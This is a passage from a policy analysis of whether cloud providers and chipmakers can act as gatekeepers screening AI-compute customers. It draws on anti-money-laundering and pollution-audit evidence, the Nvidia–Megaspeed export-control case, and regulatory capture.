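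*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses better data, from Italy. It compares the number and quality of banks' reports before and after inspections, using other banks to allow for general trends. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then took some kind of action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the crying-wolf theory would suggest.

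The Italian result suggests that a regulator can ask for more reports without necessarily getting worse ones. This is compatible with Takáts, whose model also predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting. Inspections also differ from fines, because an inspector can explain what a useful report looks like.

The danger of crying wolf may also be smaller for compute. Takáts's result depends on the bank being unable to tell the government how suspicious it is, which is realistic when banks send millions of short reports. A cloud provider with 30 very large customers could write a long report on each and say which three worried it. The danger would be much greater if the law also required reports on thousands of small customers.

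### Why higher penalties are not enough

A single fine can't suit both a provider's largest customer and its smallest. Suppose a developer earns a provider $2 billion in profit, and the government has a 10% chance of discovering a concealed violation. The fine would have to exceed $20 billion to outweigh the profit. If the same fine applied to small customers, the provider would report all of them or stop serving them. A penalty based on the value of the transaction avoids this, but the penalty for a small sale would then be small even when the buyer could do great harm.

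Penalties also do little when detection is very unlikely. If the chance of detection is 1%, deterring a firm with a 75% margin would take a penalty of 75 times the value of the sale. A court might refuse to uphold that, and the firm might go bankrupt before paying it. The government can raise the expected penalty just as much by improving detection, which also helps it find the customers.

A firm may also respond to a larger penalty by avoiding learning about suspicious activity. TD Bank's software did not monitor some transactions, so it could not produce alerts about them. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) describes how auditors have long resisted responsibility for detecting fraud because they fear that showing they can do it will make them liable when they fail. A cloud provider might similarly decide not to install software that recognises hidden training runs, because having it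 would mean explaining every warning the provider ignored.

Firms also need to know what the government expects of them. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. A small data-centre operator that doesn't understand the ownership rules may break them however large the fine is, or may turn away every customer with a Chinese-sounding name.

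### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy that changes the relationship between auditors and the firms they audit. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves.

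Plants bought favourable reports despite the system's safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, team members needed technical degrees, and an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a thorough one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the average price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

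The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010, and left about half of them under the old system. For the other 233, they changed three things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent independent experts to repeat 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within days.

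In the second year, they also paid auditors according to accuracy. The least accurate third received 35,000 rupees per audit, the middle third 40,000 and the most accurate third 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors placed 73% of readings for particles in chimney smoke just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Independent experts found only 19% in that range, and most of the true readings were higher. Auditors still misreported under the new system, but much less. They placed 39% of readings in that range, when the true figure was 14%.

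The plants also polluted less. Average particle levels fell from above 250 parts per million to below 200, against a limit of 150. One measure of water pollution fell by about half. The extra auditing and repeat visits cost about $580 per plant per year, while Duflo and colleagues put the value of the cleaner air and water at about $7,275. They warn that this valuation is very uncertain, and they can't rule out that the change had no net benefit.

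The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Repeat visits may have mattered most, because even an auditor who no longer depends on the plant could be lazy. Or the flat fee may have mattered most, because it was enough to pay for a proper audit.

In a second part of the experiment, a random half of a larger group of plants received extra visits from government inspectors. Inspections rose from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year, and the regulator issued more than twice as many citations. But it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as closing a plant, and in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. Finding more violations had little effect while serious penalties remained rare, and a compute regulator that received excellent reports but seldom acted on them could likewise expect the reports to have little effect.

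### Rewards for a good report

Another way to weaken the incentive to underreport is to pay for reports that turn out to be right. Cunningham argues that the law relies almost entirely on threats against gatekeepers, and that rewards might persuade them to do useful work they now avoid. He cites psychological evidence that rewards can change behaviour more effectively than punishments. His article proposes a framework for financial gatekeepers but does not test it.

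In the example of the 1,000 customers, a larger reward for confirmed reports would do much less to encourage useless reports than a larger fine. If the government paid the provider $100,000 for each confirmed wrongdoer, reporting a flagged customer would earn about $15,500 on average, well above the $5,000 cost. Reporting a cleared customer would earn only $226 on average, so the provider would report only the customers it had flagged.

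But $100,000 would not persuade a provider to give up a customer that brought in $2 billion, though it might persuade an employee, who wouldn't lose that revenue. Cunningham describes existing American schemes that reward informants. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. The tax authorities and the securities regulator have also paid informants. A bounty for cloud employees would have to come from the provider's penalty or a public fund, since dangerous AI development produces no stolen money to recover.

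Rewards can create bad incentives too. A provider could accept a suspicious customer to collect the reward later, or be quicker to report a rival. A reward that doesn't depend on catching anyone may be safer. For example, under a BIS scheme, approved foreign data centres get their chips faster.

### Why Apple complied and Facebook did not

Fines and rewards may also be too small for companies as large as the providers to notice. Bendix and MacKay's *Fox in the Henhouse* compares how Apple and Facebook responded between 2010 and 2020, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, told them to police outside app developers. Both companies resisted at first, and both were earning money from the developers' conduct.

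Apple took 30% of developers' sales. Some developers made free games in which children could spend real money without knowing it, because entering a parent's password allowed further purchases for 15 minutes. One child spent $2,600 on a single game. The FTC told Apple in 2012 to do more, but over ten months the share of children's games in its store that had such purchases rose from 11% to 30%.

But parents could see the charges on their credit card bills. They complained, newspapers and television programmes covered the story, and some parents sued. Apple settled the lawsuit in February 2013 and began explaining the purchases to users two months later. In 2014 it agreed to pay affected customers $32.5 million and accepted a 20-year FTC order. Bendix and MacKay judge that Apple has followed the order scrupulously. The payment was less than 1% of the roughly $5 billion a year that Apple made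 from app developers' sales, so it can hardly explain the change on its own.

Facebook neglected its duty to monitor developers' privacy safeguards, and secretly let dozens of developers keep collecting information about users' friends. When it learned that a developer was misusing data, a manager typically called the developer and asked for assurances. Users received no bill that could have alerted them to the misuse. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica paid 270,000 people to take a personality test, and through them obtained data on about 87 million of their friends. Facebook cut off the firm's access only after a wave of news reports in March 2018. In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and required annual independent audits.

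Bendix and MacKay conclude that large technology companies police their business partners when a failure reliably sets off public complaints. Their evidence covers only two companies, Apple and Facebook, so it is hard to separate the effect of complaints from the cost of complying. Apple could warn parents without changing its business, while Facebook earned more than 98% of its revenue from advertising built on personal data.

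Compute providers look more like Facebook on both counts. Giving up a large customer would be expensive, and nobody directly loses money when a cloud company rents chips to a military buyer that hides its identity. The people most likely to complain are honest customers whom the provider has refused or delayed, and their complaints would push it to check less.

### Which remedies could work for compute?

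A regulator can't copy the whole Gujarat experiment by assigning customers to cloud providers at random. A developer needs a provider with enough of the right chips, and can't move a training run to another company every year. Even with random assignment, the provider would still depend on the developer for revenue.

But a regulator could assign independent auditors at random to check the provider's work, and pay them from a levy on the industry. This would improve on Avellar and Grunewald's proposal to use private auditors accredited by BIS. Gujarat's auditors were accredited too, but they still falsified reports while the plants were paying them.

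The auditors should re-examine customers the provider has cleared, as well as those it has reported, because under-reporting leaves no report to check. For a provider with 30 customers above the threshold, repeating a fifth of the investigations would mean six a year, at a cost of $300,000 if each costs $50,000. The auditors would also need to sample accounts below the threshold, to see whether the provider had failed to notice that several belonged to one customer.

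Test orders could supplement these audits. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. A regulator could set up a fictitious company with a hidden foreign owner and try to rent chips. This would be cheap for an order of a few hundred chips, but a fictitious company could hardly pass as the buyer of 25,000.

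Randomly chosen auditors would know each provider's systems less well than a firm it had used for years, and every outsider who saw the records could leak a developer's secrets. Few people have the necessary technical skills, and many of them have worked for the companies they would be auditing. An audit also couldn't stop a run that finished before the auditor arrived, so the provider would still have to act on what it saw.

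Duflo and colleagues thought their reforms would matter less for Gujarat's largest plants, whose auditors are mostly big non-profit institutions with reputations to protect. Similar reforms might also matter less for a hyperscaler with a careful compliance department than for a small neocloud that needs every customer. But a hyperscaler can also own billions of dollars of shares in one developer, and Gujarat's auditors did not have that kind of conflict of interest.

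## What happened when Nvidia had to screen Megaspeed?

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, are the best-documented recent case of a chip firm screening a large customer. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed sent Nvidia's chips on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no prosecutor had announced charges against it by early December 2026. Nvidia had trouble working out how many chips Megaspeed had and where they were, and more chips seem to have reached Megaspeed after Nvidia says it cut the company off.

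The evidence is uneven. The US and Singaporean governments have published short accounts, and two Nvidia executives have testified to Congress. Much of the rest comes from Bloomberg and The New York Times, which relied on trade records and anonymous sources.

### A new customer with billions to spend

Alice Huang became Megaspeed's managing director in 2023, according to CBS News. The company had no revenue that year. In 2024, its revenue was $294 million and its assets grew about 90-fold to almost $3 billion, according to corporate records cited by the Associated Press (2026).

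Megaspeed spent at least $4.8 billion on hardware containing Nvidia chips or other Nvidia products from June 2024 to February 2026, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* reports that Megaspeed has spent $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023 on hardware that included more than 136,000 chips.

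In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Senator Cotton (2025) summarised an early New York Times investigation of Megaspeed. He put the company's purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year. Megaspeed was therefore a valuable customer, but Nvidia could have managed without it far more easily than without Microsoft or Amazon.

Cotton described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese company, and asked the Commerce Department to look into its ownership. A Chinese parent would have brought Megaspeed under the existing licence requirement, even for chips it bought in Singapore or Malaysia.

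Other warning signs were easier to check. A bank would have asked how a company with no revenue in 2023 could pay for billions of dollars of equipment. Cotton relates that the newspaper found near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia, where the few employees rarely saw the executives. US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. There could be innocent explanations, since a young cloud company may have rich investors and be waiting for a power connection. But a new customer and idle chips both resemble red flags in the guidance BIS issued in May 2025, when Megaspeed had already been buying for about a year.

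### Investigators ask for the sales records

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement it issued with the Department of Justice on 17 November (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The departments do not credit Nvidia with alerting them, and the order of events suggests that the government's request prompted the listing.

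According to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026), Singapore's police and customs began a separate investigation in February 2025, starting with suspected false declarations about server purchases. Companies under investigation had sent the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. On 24 June 2025, BIS inspected Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. The police interviewed her the same day and took her passport.

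The police could not answer their question from documents filed in Singapore. They also wanted information from Supermicro, the American server maker, but the ministry says the company gave them only limited cooperation. The police asked the US authorities for help in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but the ministry says they have received little help.

### Nvidia's lawyer contacts the government

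Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance, customer checks and dealings with government agencies. *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes this from a summary by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee majority's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) also summarises Teter's own testimony. In 2025 he learned that Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. Teter understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and soon afterwards to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs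 BIS. Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials, who reportedly replied that it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an ongoing investigation.

Newspapers had already reported much of this from unnamed sources. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported that Teter called Kessler in late summer 2025 to ask whether BIS had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. The New York Times reported that in August Teter emailed the agents on the case and told them Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the rules.

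Weeks after Teter's call, someone told the investigators to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. They also received an instruction not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. The Commerce Department has not identified who gave the first instruction or said whether either instruction affected the case. YAC News cautions that the timing does not show that the call led to the first instruction. Requiring investigators to clear contact with Nvidia could protect an investigation from improper contacts, but it could also let a political appointee decide what they may ask the company that holds many of the records.

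Some officials thought the contact had broken procedure and could taint the case, according to the Times. The Justice Department then asked the Commerce Department to pause its work, and later took over. In their joint statement, the departments mentioned neither the contact nor a pause, and said only that the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June inspection. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) points out that the departments wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not identify which reports were inaccurate.

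A BIS spokesman said the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book". Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments through third countries.

### More chips arrive

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found all of Megaspeed's hardware where it should be. That same month, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million (about $45,000 each), according to Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg examined. The GB300 was among Nvidia's most advanced products.

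In December, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Bloomberg contacted all eight, and two said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

Nvidia had also given US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 chips too low.

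The imports don't prove that any chips went to China, because Megaspeed could have used them in Malaysia. But they are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's position that it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. An Nvidia spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the ban was still in place, and that the Commerce Department had since allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. It seems unlikely that 17,544 GB300s were replacements. Megaspeed may have ordered them before June, or a server maker may have sold them without Nvidia's approval.

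### Blacklisting, testimony and no charges

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers evade export controls. Nvidia said it had looked into Megaspeed and found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

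On the day he resigned, Megaspeed said that it took US export controls "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with BIS. It had also hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send them an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, then said his country would continue its own investigation, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

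Jensen Huang told House lawmakers on 1 December that he did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Two days later he acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

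The joint statement mentions 17 people charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but announces no charges against Megaspeed. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in chip-smuggling investigations. In February 2026, Singapore's police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people remains open.

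### What inspections could establish

Nvidia did inspect, which required some idea of who its final customers were. But the visits gave it less assurance than it claimed. Two of the eight operators said they had no Megaspeed hardware. They may have been mistaken, or the hardware may have moved between Nvidia's visit and Bloomberg's call. Otherwise, Nvidia either visited the wrong places or gave Washington an inaccurate account of its visits.

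A visit confirms only that certain chips are in a building on a certain day. The owner can move them the next week, and seeing chips in a warehouse doesn't show where anyone intends to use them. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers replaced the real servers with dummies.

Teter indicated to the House committees that in 2025 he might not have treated it as a sign of smuggling if Nvidia couldn't locate up to 50 chips from the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Whether this was careless depends on how many chips Nvidia looked for. If it had tried to find all 136,000 and missed 50, less than 0.04% would be missing, and bad record-keeping could explain that. If it had picked 50 at random and found none, hardly any of the 136,000 could have been where Megaspeed said they were.

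Checking a random sample of chips would have tested Megaspeed's account with little work. If a tenth of the chips had gone missing, an inspector who picked 50 serial numbers at random and without warning would have had only about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of finding all 50 chips present. This would work only if the inspector had a complete list of serial numbers, and Nvidia's count suggests that it may not have had one.

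### How sales through intermediaries hid the total

If Megaspeed bought 136,000 chips in all, the 50,000 missing from Nvidia's count would be more than a third of them. The proportion could be different if Nvidia's count covered a shorter period. Nobody has shown publicly whether Nvidia knowingly left those chips out or didn't know they had gone to Megaspeed.

An honest error is plausible, because Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker. Suppose a server maker buys 20,000 chips, then sells 8,000 to Megaspeed and 5,000 to a trading company, which resells them to Megaspeed. Nvidia's books would show only the sale of 20,000 chips to the server maker. If Nvidia asked the server maker how many went to Megaspeed, it would hear 8,000. Megaspeed would actually have bought 13,000, but Nvidia could learn about the other 5,000 only from Megaspeed or the trading company.

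Selling through intermediaries can also be convenient for a chip firm. Nvidia was paid regardless of who the final customer was, and the less it knew, the easier it would be to argue that it had not knowingly supplied a forbidden customer. That argument became much weaker in May 2025, when investigators asked about indirect sales to Megaspeed by name. Nvidia then had a strong reason to get complete lists from its server makers. The remote access rule now requires exporters to investigate their customers, but a chip firm that learns about its customers from server makers will still depend on what they report.

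The government had the same problem. Officials who relied on Nvidia's count would have underestimated how many chips they were looking for, and Singapore's police say they could not get enough information about Supermicro. If server makers had to report each chip's serial number and buyer directly to BIS, an investigator could compare those reports with Nvidia's list. A trading company in Singapore could still resell the chips without telling anyone, but investigators would at least know which buyer to question first.

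### When did Nvidia refuse?

Nvidia and the US government have given several accounts of how and when Nvidia cut Megaspeed off.

| Date of the account | Who gave it | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | Nvidia, to Bloomberg | Nvidia had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed, and the answer was no |
| About August 2026 | Teter, to a White House official | Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang |
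| November 2026 | Nvidia, to The Wall Street Journal | Nvidia banned all sales and shipments in June 2025 |
| 17 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice departments | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 |
| 2 December 2026 | Teter, to House committees | He ordered the block in October 2025 |

The account of Teter's conversation with the White House official comes from an unnamed person familiar with the call. Some of the other accounts may be compatible. For instance, Nvidia's staff could have listed Megaspeed in June, and Teter could have ordered a stricter block in October, after the first New York Times investigation. But the reply to Bloomberg in November 2025 is odd if Nvidia had banned the company five months earlier.

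Teter's testimony may explain the later imports. He indicated that Nvidia may never have told its server makers about the block, even though they distribute its products in Southeast Asia. If so, a server maker could have accepted an order from Megaspeed that Nvidia's own staff would have refused. Megaspeed was also still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026, which might have reassured a server maker that checked Nvidia's list of partners.

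BIS's listing of Megaspeed is stronger than Nvidia's refusal because it binds every seller of American chips, including server makers and resellers. It came 17 months after the date the government gives for that refusal. The government has not explained the delay, though it may have waited to avoid disrupting a criminal investigation. But the Entity List also identifies companies by name, so a newly formed company could still place an order until somebody connected it with Megaspeed.

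### One lawyer with conflicting jobs

Most banks separate the employees who win customers from those who investigate them. At Nvidia, the person in charge of checking customers also took up a customer's problem with the government, because executives who had just met that customer wanted it done. Teter told the House committees that one "must consider the possibility" that Jensen Huang wanted him to do this as a favour to Alice Huang.

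Although the personal relationship was unusual, the commercial conflict was ordinary, since any sales executive would want to know whether a customer that had bought billions of dollars of chips was about to lose its managers or its licence to trade. Export law has no equivalent of the suspicious activity reports that banks file in secret, so Nvidia's lawyer was free to talk to both the customer and the investigators within a short time. A law requiring chip firms to report would need to forbid this, and would probably have to require a compliance officer who did not answer to the sales team or lobby for the company.

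### What the case leaves open about AI safety

Investigators wanted to know who owned Megaspeed and where its chips were. AI safety screening would also have to establish how the chips were being used, and the public accounts of this case contain almost nothing about that.

Nvidia also had a law to apply, even though the facts were unclear. A chip firm that suspected an American customer of unsafe AI development would usually have no law to apply, so it might act even more slowly than Nvidia did.

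One case can't show how often screening fails. Megaspeed became famous because something appeared to go wrong and because of its chief executive's private life, whereas suspicious buyers whom salesmen turn away rarely make the news. A cloud provider might also have done better than Nvidia, because it would have kept the chips in its own data centres and dealt with the customer directly rather than through a distributor.

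Megaspeed is a cloud company, so a scheme that relied on cloud providers to check their customers would have made it one of the gatekeepers.

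## Could the gatekeepers capture the regulator that relies on them?

A regulator that asked Nvidia and Amazon to check AI customers would also have to check the two companies themselves, and they could use their position to shape the rules. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of this danger, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A rule can be worth billions to a few firms while costing each member of the public a few dollars, so the firms have much more reason to lobby. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits to hold back a competitor, while farmers with trucks wanted high ones. He found that limits tended to be higher in states where more farmers had trucks.

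Stigler was mainly thinking of firms that want regulation because it keeps competitors out. The largest cloud providers might welcome elaborate screening rules because the fixed costs would burden small providers more. Nvidia, by contrast, has mostly wanted fewer restrictions. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), call it corrosive capture when an industry weakens regulation.

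People often allege capture simply because they dislike a decision. Carpenter and Moss therefore set a stricter test, under which a critic has to:

- set out what the public interest required, so that others can dispute it;
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry sought this change and plausibly caused at least part of it.

They also require the pattern to be consistent or repeated. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. A weakly captured compute regulator might therefore still be worth having.

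### How the firms could gain influence

The regulator would get most of its information from the firms. BIS already relies on them for most of its information about chips, and Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips was 50,000 too low. Mollman and Feldman report that when senators asked Jensen Huang about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, he said it was difficult to know the final users because "obviously they're not my customers". He also described Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's new technology for verifying the identity and location of chips. This could help, but officials who used it would still depend on Nvidia for the information they need to check the company.

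Questioning executives under oath doesn't fill the gap. In his House interview, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committee chairmen's count, reported in IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026).

BIS has few people to do its own checking. In early 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million for that fiscal year. Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in that much in about four hours, and it takes in the $450 million that the administration has requested for 2027 in about nine. Cuts to the budget have also been proposed, and Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes bipartisan anger at them.

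However, weak enforcement can have causes other than capture. Former officials quoted in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling, but they also describe "chaos" and "micromanaging". An agency run that way might neglect its work even if no company had lobbied it.

Firms also help to write the conditions they must enforce. In February 2026 the US government was willing to let ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, buy Nvidia's H200 chips. But Nvidia had not accepted the know-your-customer requirement as drafted, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026). *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the chairmen of two House committees later said Nvidia had helped Chinese companies such as Alibaba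 negotiate the security conditions for H200s. If the chairmen are right, a gatekeeper was helping its customers negotiate how closely it would have to monitor them.

Officials need technical advice. They can't sensibly decide when two data centres count as "linked", for instance, without asking people who run data centres. A June 2026 Senate bill to reform BIS would set up technical advisory committees (Bennet 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). Whether these committees increase or reduce the firms' influence would depend on who sits on them. If most of the engineers on them work for Nvidia and Amazon, the agency will hear one side's view of what is practical.

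Officials may also go easy on an industry they hope to work for. Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop* reports that two former prosecutors who had specialised in export controls at the Justice and Commerce departments were opening a law firm in Washington. This is weak evidence of capture, because such lawyers can teach companies to comply with the rules as well as to resist them. An official who wants to sell that expertise later may also prefer strict rules, because they create more work for lawyers.

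The government also depends on these firms for its own computing. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It could hardly punish one of them by cutting it off without disrupting its own work. In the opinion article *Trump hands the tech bros control over policy*, Porter (2026) argues that the administration regards Nvidia as indispensable to American AI.

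### The government's share of chip sales to China

The US government has also arranged to make money from some of the sales it regulates. In April 2025, it barred Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, then reversed the ban. According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from chip sales to China. But Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that he told the administration the company would not pay because he saw no legal basis for it (*Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales*, News Made Clear, 2026). So Nvidia may never have paid the 15%.

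In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% surcharge. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that other American chipmakers could have the same terms. Huang told Congress that Trump had first asked for 50%. Huang offered 15% and accepted 25%.

The government had to find a legal way to collect the money, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. So it made the charge an import duty. The Taiwanese manufacturer ships the chips to the United States for inspection, customs officers collect the 25%, and the chips then leave for China, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump imposed the duty in January 2026 under a law that lets a president restrict imports to protect national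 security.

A court might still see this as an export tax in disguise, because the chips enter the country only to leave it again. But Nvidia, which has the most obvious grounds to sue, has little reason to, because it would risk losing a market that Huang called "a big gift". He said that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% on its newer Blackwell chips too.

The sums are large compared with BIS's budget. Nvidia said in November 2026 that the H200 and related chips had brought in $2.4 billion in China in a quarter. If the duty applied to all of that, the government collected about $600 million, more than BIS would receive in a year under the administration's request. Huang, who has an interest in making the Chinese market sound large, estimated that the market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. A 25% duty on sales of that size would bring the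 government $25 billion a year.

The money goes into general federal revenue, so a BIS licensing officer gains nothing by approving a sale. But a president who wants revenue can direct the agency that decides on licences. This conflict of interest would get worse if the government, which already owns about 10% of Intel, bought shares in Nvidia, as Trump says he has considered. A government that wanted its shares to rise would have a reason to approve exports and be lenient about violations.

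Trump also has personal ties to Nvidia. He owns shares in the company, according to Porter, and *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026) reports that Nvidia pledged $25 million to his White House ballroom project. Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former managing director. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pushed Nvidia's board to bring him back, which it did. A BIS official who wanted to penalise Nvidia would know all of this.

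The company may not be the one in control, though. The economist Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians can extract money from an industry by threatening it with costly rules. A president who bans a product and then lets its maker sell it in return for a 25% cut fits that description fairly well. Either way, officials have less reason to ask whether a particular sale is safe.

### What industry has won and lost

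American lobbying disclosures are of limited use for tracing influence, and policy outcomes are more informative. A company has to report its total spending and name the bills it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each or what it asked for. Amazon reports well over $10 million a year, while Nvidia reported less than $1 million in 2024 and has spent much more since. The forms would not show how much a phone call between Huang and the president influenced policy.

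| Proposal | What the firms wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for foreign cloud customers, 2021 to 2024 | Cloud providers objected | No final rule |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Nvidia and Oracle attacked it, and Microsoft asked for changes | BIS declined to enforce it |
| Chip Security Act, introduced May 2025 | Nvidia argued against tracking features and remote off-switches in chips | Not yet law |
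| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Nvidia opposed it, while Microsoft and Amazon supported it | Congress left it out of the annual defence bill |
| A weaker Blackwell chip for China, late 2025 | Nvidia wanted to sell it | Officials blocked it |
| H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Nvidia wanted access | Allowed, with a 25% duty |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Nvidia and the clouds had no formal chance to comment first | In force |

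The firms have won more often than they have lost, but the table can't show that lobbying was the reason. The Trump administration had its own objections to the Diffusion Rule, for example.

Nvidia did not get everything it asked for, even from a friendly president. Officials including Secretary of State Marco Rubio blocked the weaker Blackwell chip only weeks before Trump allowed the H200, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the remote access rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, but Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, so it is weak evidence about BIS's independence. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, notes that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry. One would not expect that of a thoroughly captured agency, although the largest firms can still go directly to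 the White House.

### The 879,868 chips that Commerce approved

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that are normally confidential. Chipmakers had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia H200s. Measured in H100s, the approved total is roughly half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

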